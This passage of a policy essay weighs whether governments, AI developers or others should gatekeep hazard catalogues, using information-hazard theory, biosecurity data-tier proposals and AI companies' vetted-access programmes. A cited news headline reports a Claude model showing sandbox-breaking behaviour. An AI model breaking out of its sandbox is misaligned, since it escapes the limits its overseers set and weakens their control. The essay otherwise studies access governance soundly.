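# Who should decide who may read catalogues of future catastrophic technologies

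## What such a catalogue is, and what a legitimate gatekeeper would need

A catalogue of future catastrophic technologies, also called a hazard registry, is an organised record of technologies that could cause a catastrophe, compiled before they exist or while few people can get hold of them. Its purpose is defensive, because people who know years ahead that a certain weapon is possible can use that time to develop detectors, vaccines or software fixes, or to negotiate treaties. But the same record would save an attacker the work of finding out which weapons are possible, so whoever keeps a catalogue also has to decide who may read it. The person or body that decides is the gatekeeper. National governments, AI companies, scientific academies and international organisations are all candidates for the role, and some people think that nobody should hold it.

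### What an entry contains

Each entry in the catalogue can have up to four layers: the name of a danger, the mechanism by which it works, the method for producing it, and the defence against it. Take zip rot, an invented and harmless example. The name layer contains only the fact that someone could make a powder that jams every zip fastener in a city. The mechanism is that the powder seeds a crystal, which grows between metal teeth wherever the metal is bare. The method is the recipe for the powder. The defence is a wax that seals the metal and a test strip that changes colour when the powder is present.

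An attacker who reads only the name learns that somebody competent thinks zips are worth attacking, which narrows his search from thousands of possibilities. A defender (anyone who would use the entry to prevent, detect or limit the harm) can use the name to ask for a budget and put someone on the problem, but she can't choose a wax until she knows the mechanism. Unfortunately, the mechanism also helps a skilled attacker, since a good chemist who knows about the crystal can probably work out the recipe alone. The recipe adds little for that chemist, but it greatly helps an unskilled attacker, who could never have worked it out himself. Hardly any defenders need the recipe, because one laboratory could test the wax against real powder and everyone else could rely on its results.

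The defence is the layer that a gatekeeper should be most eager to share, because it protects people only if they can use it. But it also reveals something about the threat. Anyone who sees a city waxing its zips can guess that zips are in danger and that bare metal is the reason. Similarly, attackers compare a repaired program with the old version to find the flaw that the repair closed. So "publish the defences and hide the rest" is a decent starting rule, but the gatekeeper still has to think about each entry.

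### Information hazards

The usual vocabulary for this problem comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Information Hazards* (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He set aside the harm done by falsehoods.

Bostrom sorted these hazards partly by the form the information takes, and some of his categories closely match the layers of an entry. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear bomb, and corresponds to the method. An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details, and corresponds roughly to the mechanism. Bostrom thinks that a suitably prepared developer may need only the idea, and that even a bare demonstration that something is possible can help. An attention hazard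 arises when someone increases a risk merely by pointing out a potent possibility, even one that is already public knowledge. He reasons that an adversary has to search among countless ways of doing harm, and anyone who singles out the best ones has done much of the searching for the adversary.

The attention hazard is a particular problem for a catalogue because the job of a curator (the person or body that decides what goes in) is to single things out. A catalogue could consist entirely of facts from published journals and still be dangerous to publish. It would also become more dangerous as the curators got better at their job, since a well-ranked list of humanity's worst vulnerabilities is more useful to an attacker than a rambling one.

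Bostrom writes that the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing about it, and that ignorance often carries greater dangers than knowledge. Clumsy suppression can also backfire. Peter Wright's memoir *Spycatcher*, which Bostrom calls rather dull, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Bostrom also notes that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and he quotes Arthur Kantrowitz's observation that for many insiders access to classified material is the chief source of their power. A gatekeeper who says that an entry is too dangerous to release may be right, but may also like the power that comes with withholding it.

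### The urn of inventions

Much of the motivation for compiling such a catalogue comes from Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. No ball can be put back once it is drawn, and Bostrom attributes the absence of a black one so far to luck.

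Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation first leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In this condition, which is the present one, governments can't reliably stop every small group within their borders, states can't reliably cooperate when their vital interests are at stake, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

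In his main thought experiment, anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. The physicist Leo Szilard, who conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would then have wanted his colleagues to stop publishing. If he didn't tell them why, few of them would listen, and if he did, he would spread the secret. Any gatekeeper who turns an applicant away faces a smaller version of this problem, because an honest explanation for the refusal may reveal what the applicant isn't allowed to know.

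Bostrom points out that when many people can each act alone, the chance that at least one does approaches certainty as the group grows. If each of *n* readers has an independent probability *p* of leaking an entry, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 1 per cent, the chance is about 10 per cent for ten readers and 63 per cent for a hundred. With *p* at 0.1 per cent, it is about 10 per cent for a hundred readers. Real readers aren't independent, so these figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that careful vetting can let a gatekeeper admit many more readers at the same risk. A well-meaning reader might also leak an entry, sincerely believing that more people could then work on countermeasures, or that citizens cannot control a government that justifies drastic measures with secret facts. The American magazine *The Progressive* published secrets of the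 hydrogen bomb in the late 1970s for much the same reason as the second, despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy.

Bostrom considers censorship a stopgap at best, since other people will rediscover what the censor hides. He is equally doubtful about risk assessment, which lowers a risk only if it leads somebody to take another countermeasure. By that reasoning, a catalogue that no capable defender may read has no benefit to offset its risks.

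### Mapping the technologies before they arrive

If the colour of every ball were a complete surprise, nobody could write a catalogue. Bostrom relaxes the metaphor to deal with this. He suggests that the balls may have textures that hint at their colour, and that strings may tie some of them together, so that pulling out one drags others along.

Milan Ćirković, of the Astronomical Observatory of Belgrade, wants to go much further. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a preprint on the PhilSci Archive, he criticises Bostrom for treating invention as essentially random and then proposing to police the results. Ćirković instead proposes a map of possible technologies, like the "tech tree" in strategy games, that would show which depend on which. Analysts could then identify the branches that threaten civilisation and advise people to leave them alone.

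Ćirković argues that this is feasible because of how engineers work. Even when an invention seems sudden, its branch of technology has gone through a long process of development and testing, in which each step builds on established or neighbouring techniques. A good car mechanic can find a fault without knowing every part, because he has a mental map of which groups of parts do what. Ćirković points to methods that combine expert surveys, patent analysis and simulations into a single ranking, as one group has done for aerospace.

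Ćirković answers the objection that the space of technologies is too complex to map mostly by listing experts who wrongly declared things impossible, such as Auguste Comte on the chemical composition of the stars. He admits that this doesn't show the problem is solvable, and it shows very little, because nobody keeps a list of the pessimists who were right. The comparison with a mechanic is also weak, since the mechanic's map describes a machine that somebody has already built. Still, a useful catalogue wouldn't need to cover the whole tree of technologies. A few well-understood branches would be enough to make the question of who may read it urgent. Ćirković never discusses that question or information hazards in the preprint, although a map with the black balls marked on it would be a nearly pure attention hazard.

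It is unclear whether anyone has built a general catalogue. Ćirković judges that humanity is "obviously far from" a comprehensive map, and the industry studies he cites cover single fields such as mining and aerospace. But this is one scholar's view of published work, and it can't rule out a classified catalogue, whose keepers would have good reason not to mention it.

Most of the evidence about gatekeeping therefore has to come from near relatives:

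- The dispute of 2011–12 over two papers on making H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets shows scientists and officials arguing over who may read a method, but it concerned two finished studies and no standing record.
- Biosecurity Data Levels, a proposed scale for restricting biological data according to the harm that people could do with AI models trained on them, show how one might grade material for access, though a proposal has no track record of refusals and mistakes.
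- SecureDNA, a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA against a list of hazards that customers can't read, comes closest in form to a guarded catalogue, but software does the checking, so it reveals little about how people with access would behave.
- Project Glasswing, through which the AI company Anthropic gives selected organisations a model that is good at finding software flaws, shows how a firm chooses its defenders. What those defenders get is a capability, however. A reader of a list learns what the curators wrote down, whereas the user of such a model can produce entries that nobody has written yet.

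### Who writes, who reads, who hears appeals

Control of the catalogue involves at least three separate decisions. The curator decides what goes in, the gatekeeper decides who reads it, and somebody has to hear complaints from people who think either of them got it wrong.

One body could both curate the catalogue and control access to it, but the two jobs are prone to different mistakes. A curator can miss a danger, or include so many harmless things that the warnings lose their force. A gatekeeper can let in a future attacker, or shut out a laboratory that would have found the defence. Someone who does both jobs can conceal a poor entry by declaring it too sensitive to show to critics. But separating the jobs weakens secrecy, because the people who write an entry have read it before any gatekeeper decides who else may, and judges who hear an appeal must read it too.

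A researcher can appeal a refusal only if she knows there was something to refuse. If the catalogue hides even the names of its entries, the people with the best grounds for complaint won't know to appeal. A gatekeeper that wants a working appeals process therefore has to either publish at least some of the first layer, and accept the attention hazard that comes with it, or appoint someone inside to argue on behalf of people who don't know what they are missing.

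### A standard for legitimacy

An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, which includes making rules and penalizing people who break them. It is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it has this right. A gatekeeper could have either kind of legitimacy without the other. For a catalogue, distrust is dangerous even when the gatekeeper deserves trust, because scientists who distrust it may publish anyway.

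The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane drew this distinction when they proposed a test for bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the International Monetary Fund. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), they argued that people subject to a legitimate institution have moral reasons to follow its rules, or at least not to obstruct them, that don't depend on judging each rule to be good. This applies to a person whom a gatekeeper turns away. She can't assess the refusal on its merits without reading the file, so any reason she has to accept it must lie in the kind of institution that refused her.

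Buchanan and Keohane treat legitimacy as a lower standard than justice, because people disagree about what justice requires and holding out for a fully just institution would usually mean having none. State consent is not an adequate test, because many states are undemocratic and abuse their own citizens. The consent of democratic states is better but still insufficient, since officials inside the institution have a lot of discretion and democracies tend to disregard foreigners. Global democracy can't be the test because it doesn't exist. Buchanan and Keohane therefore keep the ongoing consent of democratic states as a presumptive requirement and add further conditions.

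Minimal moral acceptability means that the institution must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, such as physical security and subsistence. Most gatekeepers would pass this test. A gatekeeper would not fail merely because it refused a laboratory that could have prevented an epidemic. The laboratory would have to show that the gatekeeper owed it access, since Buchanan and Keohane warn against "duty dumping", the habit of assigning a duty to whichever institution has the means.

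To meet the test of comparative benefit, the institution has to provide something that people couldn't otherwise get. Its claim to legitimacy weakens if a feasible alternative would do significantly better and the transition would not be too burdensome. For a catalogue, one alternative is having no gatekeeper.

Integrity concerns whether an institution does what it professes to do. Their main example is the United Nations' Oil-for-Food programme, which let Iraq sell oil under sanctions to pay for food. More than half of the participating companies paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein and his associates. They also cite Randall Stone's finding that the International Monetary Fund in the 1990s systematically relaxed enforcement for countries with rich and powerful patrons. A gatekeeper would fail in the same way if it promised access to every qualified defender but in practice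 admitted its friends.

The most demanding condition is openness to challenge. Buchanan and Keohane argue that accountability needs a standard of conduct, information about whether the institution meets it, and someone able to penalise the institution if it doesn't. But accountability isn't enough. The World Bank, for example, has long been highly accountable, but only to its biggest donors. Outsiders must also be able to dispute whom the institution answers to and by what standards, which requires public justifications and information that independent groups can use. If an institution keeps withholding what outsiders need to judge it, Buchanan and Keohane presume that it is illegitimate, much as a buyer assumes the worst about a used car when the seller won't let a mechanic inspect it.

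Buchanan and Keohane's test of legitimacy includes a very strong presumption in favour of transparency, which conflicts with a gatekeeper's job of withholding information. A gatekeeper can still publish its admission rules, the names of its judges, and how many applicants it refused and from where. But it can't easily let outsiders check comparative benefit, because they would have to read the entries to see whether keeping them secret did any good. The presumption is rebuttable, however, and Buchanan and Keohane treat the substantive conditions as matters of degree. An institution might therefore fail one and still be legitimate if the alternative were bad enough and it were willing to correct itself. Any gatekeeper of such a catalogue will be tempted to claim this exception every time.

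They wrote the standard for global institutions, and it needs some adapting to cover a company or a national academy, which has no member states whose consent could count. Keohane later adapted it for places that lack both strong government and genuine democratic publics, so the adaptation has a precedent. It also has critics, including Karlsson Schaffer (2010), in *The politics of legitimacy in international institutions*. A national government has a different problem. It may have an excellent claim to rule its own citizens, but most of the people a catastrophe would kill, and most of the defenders who might want to read the entry, never voted for it.

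## The case for governments

A government can look into an applicant's criminal record, finances and foreign contacts before she reads a catalogue, and it can send her to prison if she leaks what she read. A company or an academy can't do either on its own authority. These powers would let a government admit more defenders at the same risk of a leak.

Governments also tend to know more about attackers. An academy deciding whether to release the entry on zip rot has to guess whether anyone wants to jam a city's zips, while an intelligence service may have read would-be attackers' messages. Jassi Pannu, a physician at Johns Hopkins University, made a similar point in *Bioinfohazards*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. She said many AI developers decide for themselves which dangerous biological abilities to keep out of their models, but lack the security and intelligence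 access of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests AI models.

A government can also bind firms that would never comply voluntarily. Pannu estimates that about 80 per cent of the companies that sell synthetic DNA check their orders for dangerous sequences, so an attacker can go to one of the others. Pannu (2025) argued in *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*, her testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, that federal rules would also protect the careful firms, because competitors that skip the checks can undercut them.

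Finally, citizens can vote out a government, while hardly anyone can vote out the board of an AI company. This is probably the weakest of the arguments, because voters would have to hear about a bad decision and care about it more than about issues such as taxes.

Governments could use these powers to restrict information, but the United States mostly doesn't. The Federal Select Agent Program controls who may possess certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, and violations carry legal penalties. But *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026) notes that the program covers the physical agents and not their genetic sequences, many of which anyone can download from public databases.

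### Five levels of data

The most developed plan for closing this gap comes from a group that includes Pannu and Doni Bloomfield, a law professor at Fordham University. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) presented the plan in *Science* in February, and *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) gives the details. The plan sorts pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, with tighter limits on access at each higher level. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework, but Bloomfield and colleagues claim only that those researchers, who had gathered for the fiftieth anniversary of the Asilomar conference on genetic engineering, endorsed controls on data.

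The plan targets data because AI models get their abilities from their training data. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left out the viruses that infect humans. According to Pannu, who worked on it, the model then did about as well as chance on tasks involving such viruses. But some of the researchers who wrote the framework later trained the model further on the missing kind of data and recovered part of the ability. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, call the recovered ability modest but conclude that filtering the training data isn't enough. That is a good reason to prefer a government to a conscientious developer here, because anyone who can get the missing data can undo the developer's filtering, so somebody needs authority over the data itself.

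| Level | Data it covers, in general terms | Access control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All other biological data | None, with optional monitoring |
| 1 | Data that would teach a model the general patterns of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access |
| 2 | Data on the behaviour of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which species they can infect | Identity accreditation |
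| 3 | Data on traits such as transmissibility in viruses likely to infect humans | Use approval |
| 4 | Data on variants that are worse than the known natural strains, among viruses that could cause human pandemics | Pre-screening |

Managed access usually means giving material only to vetted people, for stated purposes and under monitoring, but here it is the lightest control. Pannu describes it as little more than an account and a check that its holder is a legitimate researcher, though the system would also log her activity and limit her downloads. Identity accreditation adds firmer proof of who she is, including a physical security key. Use approval concerns the project, so she has to explain what model she wants to build and why. Pre-screening involves the most surveillance, including facial recognition.

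Pannu guesses that about 99 per cent of biological data would stay at level 0, and that the top two levels would affect a few dozen laboratories at most. She admits that nobody tracks such datasets, and that private laboratories are less transparent than government-funded ones. A government would have to find out who has this material before it could guard it.

The levels don't map neatly onto a catalogue, because the framework grades datasets and much of the danger in a catalogue lies in names and ideas. On a similar scale, ten thousand measurements of how a crystal's shape affects the jamming of zips would belong near the top, but the bare fact that crystals can jam zips would not appear at all.

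### Working on data that nobody can take home

At levels 3 and 4, researchers would work in a trusted research environment, a secured computer system where approved users analyse data they cannot take away. The researcher and her institution first sign an agreement that limits what she may do. She then writes a program and sends it to the system, which runs it on an isolated machine with no incoming internet connection and logs the job. A reviewer checks the results before she receives them. Bloomfield and colleagues would extend this check to dangerous sequences and laboratory instructions. If she trains a model on the most hazardous data, the raw model must also stay in the environment, since it would contain much of what could be learned from the data.

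Medical researchers already work this way. OpenSAFELY, which began in 2020, lets researchers run code on the health records of most people in England without seeing the records. The All of Us programme of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has more than 750,000 participants. Judd explains that researchers can see its summary data after accepting an online agreement, but they need a verified institution, ethics training and a signed agreement to see individual records, which they still can't download. Judd wants the federal government to copy this design for other kinds of biological data, including data on pathogens.

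These systems protect patients' privacy, but Bloomfield and colleagues concede that the systems haven't been proven for large-scale AI training, which might need special computing clusters. The systems are also expensive to run, so Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund a shared platform that would help small laboratories comply. Pannu says many researchers have been unhappy with the environments governments set up. She would rather governments wrote the security standards and universities or private organisations built the systems.

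A trusted research environment protects data because nobody can memorise a million measurements, but a catalogue entry might be a single sentence that any reader could remember. The method could still work for some questions. A chemist could submit a wax, and the system could test it against the stored mechanism of zip rot and report only whether the wax holds. Each answer would reveal a little, and after enough waxes she could probably work out the crystal, so the gatekeeper would have to limit her attempts.

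Another of the proposed safeguards, planting decoys, transfers badly to catalogues. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest adding fake records that honest researchers would have little reason to open. In a catalogue, an honest defender might read one and spend years preparing for a threat that was made up.

### The Pathogen Data Board

Much of the proposed governance is a response to how the NIH, the world's largest funder of basic research, has controlled access to genetic data. The NIH generally requires the scientists it funds to protect genetic data about individual people, and data-access committees of agency employees decide who may use it. Bloomfield and colleagues report that these committees can take months to decide, and that appealing against their decisions is difficult or impossible. Scientists have complained that some decisions were arbitrary or obscure, or seemed designed to block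 research that was out of favour.

The evidence for this is a 2019 article by Katrina Learned and colleagues on access to cancer data. Complaints from people who wanted data don't show how often the committees were wrong, but the pattern is easy to believe. An official who admits a thief may lose her job, while nobody hears about the treatment that a rejected applicant would have found. I expect a catalogue's gatekeeper would be more cautious still, because a single bad admission could do so much more harm.

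Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The Board would write and regularly revise the rules that assign new data to levels. The paper proposes that a neutral arbiter enforce the rules, one that is neither hostile to scientists nor the agency that funds them. Researchers would get guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal. The rules would cover everyone who produces such data, whereas many existing US rules bind only institutions that take government money.

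The rules are supposed to be objective, naming the virus families, traits and quantities of data that put a dataset at each level. Current US policy asks scientists whether they "reasonably anticipate" that an experiment will make a pathogen more infectious. Bloomfield and colleagues complain that this is too vague, but their own definitions of levels 1 to 4 rest on what data is "reasonably anticipated" to teach an AI system. They know this can't serve as the final rule, and leave the Board to turn it into something a committee can apply, which is probably the hardest part of the job.

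The plan separates the three jobs in a catalogue fairly well, since the Board writes the rules, local committees apply them and an independent body hears appeals. But the Board would itself review a set of especially worrying experiments, so it would both write and apply the rules in the cases where a mistake could do the most damage.

### One request, from classification to appeal

Suppose a virologist at a small company wants to measure how well antibodies recognise a bird virus, to design a better vaccine. She also wants to train a model on her results and similar data from another laboratory. Her company takes no government money, so US policy on dual-use research doesn't currently apply to her. Under the proposal, she would have to classify her data before collecting it, ideally with a simple tool from the Board.

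She chooses level 2 because she thinks of the virus as a disease of birds. A regional committee reviews her choice by a fixed deadline and raises it to level 3 because the virus belongs to a family that is likely to infect humans. She can accept this and put her data in a trusted research environment, or she can appeal to an independent body, much as companies can appeal against Environmental Protection Agency decisions. If the Board has done its work, the appeal will depend on whether the rules list that virus family at level 3. A judge can settle that question far more easily than whether the research is worth the risk.

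She needs approval to use the other laboratory's data, so she describes her model and its purpose. If she gets it, she sends in her code, and a reviewer releases a ranking of vaccine candidates while the model stays inside. If she is refused, she can appeal to a neutral arbiter. Bloomfield and colleagues promise her a fast decision but don't say how many days it may take.

Her appeal is feasible partly because she can name the dataset, the virus and the trait, and argue about each. Someone refused access to a catalogue entry might know only its number.

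### Untested categories and fast outbreaks

Bloomfield and colleagues present their categories as preliminary hypotheses for others to test. Their main assumption is that a model can't predict what a virus does from genetic sequences alone and also needs laboratory measurements. But they point out that several models already predict how fit a virus is from sequences alone. If such models become good enough, the costly measurements at levels 3 and 4 will matter less and ordinary sequences more. Many of those sequences are already public, and the proposal covers only new data.

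*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a University of Virginia blog post, raises a practical worry about a framework that its author otherwise admires. The framework, by Bloomfield and colleagues, would lift the restrictions on any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. But in January 2020 nobody knew that the new coronavirus would cause a pandemic. Scientists shared its genome on 10 January, and Moderna and BioNTech were choosing vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. An expert panel, which might not yet have met, would have had to decide whether to lift the restrictions before the scale of the threat was clear.

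Pannu says that designing the vaccine was quick, and that trials, approval and distribution took far longer. This only partly answers the objection, because each step depended on the one before it, so a fortnight lost at the start could have delayed everything after it. A rule that automatically lifted restrictions after a set number of unexplained cases would avoid the wait for a committee, but it would sometimes lift them for a false alarm.

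Pannu also recalls that a researcher in China published the first sequence without asking his government's permission, which complicates the case for governments. A government with firm control over pathogen data might have held the sequence back for political reasons, delaying everyone else's work.

The proposal also depends on other countries. Bloomfield and colleagues say it will work in the long run only if every nation with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules, since open data crosses borders easily. The United States has a head start because it generates most of the data at the higher levels, according to Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026) on the podcast *Scaling Laws*. But people in many countries could use the data. Chan and colleagues cite a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries.

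Pannu thinks other governments have reason to cooperate. A pandemic virus is a poor weapon for a state, which can't aim it and would have to secretly vaccinate its own people first, so the likelier users are terrorists or lone attackers whom every government wants to stop. Bloomfield and colleagues also cite the Human Genome Project as evidence that countries can agree on how to handle data. That precedent is weaker than it looks, because the project was an agreement to share data, which countries benefit from joining because they get everyone else's. A country can benefit from staying out of an agreement to withhold data, because it can attract the research that the others have made difficult.

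### What governments have adopted

No government is known to have adopted the framework. In July 2026 the White House stopped federal funding for research that makes pathogens more dangerous. The policy doesn't prohibit purely computational work, even the design of new biological agents, unless it involves an "entity of concern", according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). An interagency group will monitor developments where AI and biology meet.

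In November the White House also required everyone who receives federal life-sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers that screen their customers and orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) describes both policies and several bills, but no rule about who may read pathogen data. In *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource*, NSCEB, a commission that Congress set up to study biotechnology and national security, proposed a single government entry point for biological data. Pannu told Congress that the entry point should include tiers of access, but Judd found in May 2026 that no legislation had created it.

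Both new policies work mainly by attaching conditions to federal money, the limitation that Bloomfield and colleagues wanted to escape. If Congress doesn't act, they would accept a first version of their rules from the NIH, which also wrote early rules for research on human subjects. But a version tied to NIH grants would not cover the virologist at the small company. The power to bind private firms is perhaps the best reason to choose a government as gatekeeper, and the US government has barely used that power in this field.

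*Know your scientist*, a rival proposal for biological AI tools, would have research institutions vouch for the tools' users. The organisations that host the tools could require this immediately by changing their terms of service, without waiting for governments to act.

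## The case for AI developers

An AI company can act without waiting for Congress, and it also tends to learn of a danger before any government does, because it tests its models before releasing them. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic was testing Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic says that within a few weeks the model found thousands of flaws that the software's makers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system best known for its security, for 27 years, according to the Fortune report *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (Nolan, 2026). No government could have decided who should read about these flaws, because hardly anyone outside Anthropic knew they existed. If AI models come to write most of the entries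 in a catalogue, their developers will be the first to read them, whether or not anyone chose them for that role.

The developer's engineers can also test which questions the model answers well enough to help an attacker, then build a filter that blocks only those. A government would need their help to do the same. But as Pannu pointed out, developers lack a government's intelligence on who the attackers are.

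The best argument for developers is probably that they can watch what people do with their access. A catalogue's gatekeeper can't see what a reader does after she closes the file on zip rot. But the user of a model that runs on the company's computers has to send in every question, and the company can cut her off if the questions start to look like an attack. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's software looks for patterns of misuse across many requests, and that the company keeps most customers' data for 30 days for this purpose. Customers can still get around this protection by collecting a model's answers and training a copy on them, which Anthropic says happens on an industrial scale. A catalogue would gain similar protection only if it worked like a trusted research environment and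 never handed over the entries.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release Mythos Preview to the public. Instead, through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to about 50 organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers got a similar model. The partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the bank JPMorganChase, and Anthropic expected them to share what they learned with the rest of the industry. Anthropic had already privately warned senior US officials that the model made large cyberattacks more likely.

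The secrecy had already failed once, in March, when Anthropic accidentally published a draft blog post that described the model as far ahead of any other in cyber capabilities. After Fortune reported it, shares in several security companies fell by between 5 and 11 per cent. Anthropic had leaked the equivalent of a catalogue entry's name, but not its mechanism or method.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) lists power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware among the industries that the first group of partners had covered poorly. The company chose partners by how much damage a successful attack on their code would do. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people.

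This is a sensible way to choose partners if a few organisations can protect everyone else. Many of the new partners are vendors whose code other organisations rely on, and a vendor can fix a flaw for customers who never hear of it. But the criterion does nothing for a hospital that runs software nobody else uses, because no large vendor will fix it and an attack on it would never affect 100 million people. It also gives organisations that are already large a commercial head start. Glasswing at first had no partners in India. Anthropic didn't explain in the announcement how it made its estimates, so an organisation that it left out would have had trouble disputing them.

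Every new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access. The chance of at least one leak rises quickly with the number of partners, as it does with the number of people who read a catalogue. If each partner had a 1 per cent chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be about 39 per cent with 50 partners and 87 per cent with 200. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but a developer that quadruples its number of partners needs much better security to keep the overall risk from rising.

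By June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, by Anthropic's own count. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking the flaws, reporting them to the people who maintain the software and installing the repairs. Until the flaws are repaired, the list of them is a catalogue that would be useful to a thief. There is some evidence that the repairs are working. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said he had hunted for bugs with successive Claude models all year and found fewer and subtler ones each time. Even so, the newest model roughly doubled the discovery rate of the one before, so a clean scan with one model is weak evidence that software is secure once the next model arrives.

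### How the EU's cybersecurity agency got in

The European Commission began seeking access to Mythos in April but was long unsuccessful, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and representatives of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Meanwhile, OpenAI wrote to the Commission to offer access to its new model, the privacy association IAPP reported. Commission officials travelled to San Francisco to negotiate, and over the last weekend of May Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Glasswing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) attributed this to people familiar with the matter.

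ENISA still had to wait about three more months. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* attributes the delay to arguments over the nature and scope of the access, and to a US government directive in June that temporarily barred foreigners from the model. By the time ENISA could start testing Mythos 5, for defensive purposes only, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA didn't get.

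The ENISA case weakens the claim that developers act quickly. Anthropic could restrict its model overnight, but it took about five months to give access to ENISA, the public agency responsible for defending Europe's networks. An agency that couldn't send officials to California might have waited longer. A government data committee, even a slow one, would at least have given ENISA a formal way to apply.

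### Who qualifies, and who checks

Since then both companies have built application processes. OpenAI began a pilot in February 2026, when it released what was then its most capable cybersecurity model, and offered $10 million in credits for defenders, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly following Anthropic's lead in restricting access to powerful cybersecurity AI*. The programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers, Blue and Red. Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, describes three tiers. OpenAI also has a programme for biologists.

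| Programme | Who can apply | What applicants must show | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Identity, the nature of their security work, basic account security | Anthropic, within a target of two days |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations that test systems by attacking them | Stronger security, background checks on staff, evidence of competence | Anthropic, within a target of two weeks |
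| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems such as power grids | Authority to test those systems, and work that the tier below doesn't allow | Anthropic, in collaboration with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations, and individuals aged 18 or over | Identity and intended use, plus a physical security key for individuals | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | A need for advanced, authorised security testing | OpenAI |
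| OpenAI, biology | Organisations | A research purpose that fits the institution's mission, and controls on insiders | OpenAI |

The biology programme requires the most paperwork. Under OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, an applicant must list its uses and keep to them, name a person to watch for insider threats, and tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse. OpenAI has a separate access route for GPT-Rosalind, its most capable line of models for biology.

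Much of this vetting relies on the applicant's word. An organisation that wants Red Team Access attests that it has carried out background checks, whereas a government could do the checks itself. The companies ask for some evidence that is hard to fake, such as professional certifications or public credit for finding a known flaw. This evidence is a better sign of competence than of good intentions, since an excellent hacker could have it whatever their intentions.

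The two-day target is much shorter than the months NIH committees can take to release genetic data. One reason may be that approved applicants are paying customers, so a company has an incentive to approve them that a committee of officials lacks. However, OpenAI says that buying its products doesn't guarantee admission to its Daybreak programme.

Appeals are the companies' weakest point. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, but it also judges the new application. OpenAI's support staff can't override a failed identity check or explain why it failed. OpenAI also admits that it made a technical error in verifying some individual users, removed their access when it corrected the error, and told them to reapply without guaranteeing they would regain access. Both companies reserve the right to withdraw access at their sole discretion, although Anthropic ties this to activity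 that breaks its policies.

### Answers that depend on who asks

Once a company knows who its users are, its model can answer the same question differently for different people. A model asked about zip rot could tell anyone that the wax works, explain the crystal only to a verified fastener chemist, and refuse to give anyone the recipe. This approach, called tiered refusal, would let a gatekeeper treat each layer of an entry separately without preparing a different document for every kind of reader.

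Researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, have worked out what such a policy might look like in biology. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, sorted 542 questions, all written by specialists with doctorates, into three sets:

- *Catastrophe Avoidance* (249 questions) covers matters such as how to get hold of the most dangerous pathogens. Models should refuse everyone, except perhaps a few specially vetted people who test the safeguards.
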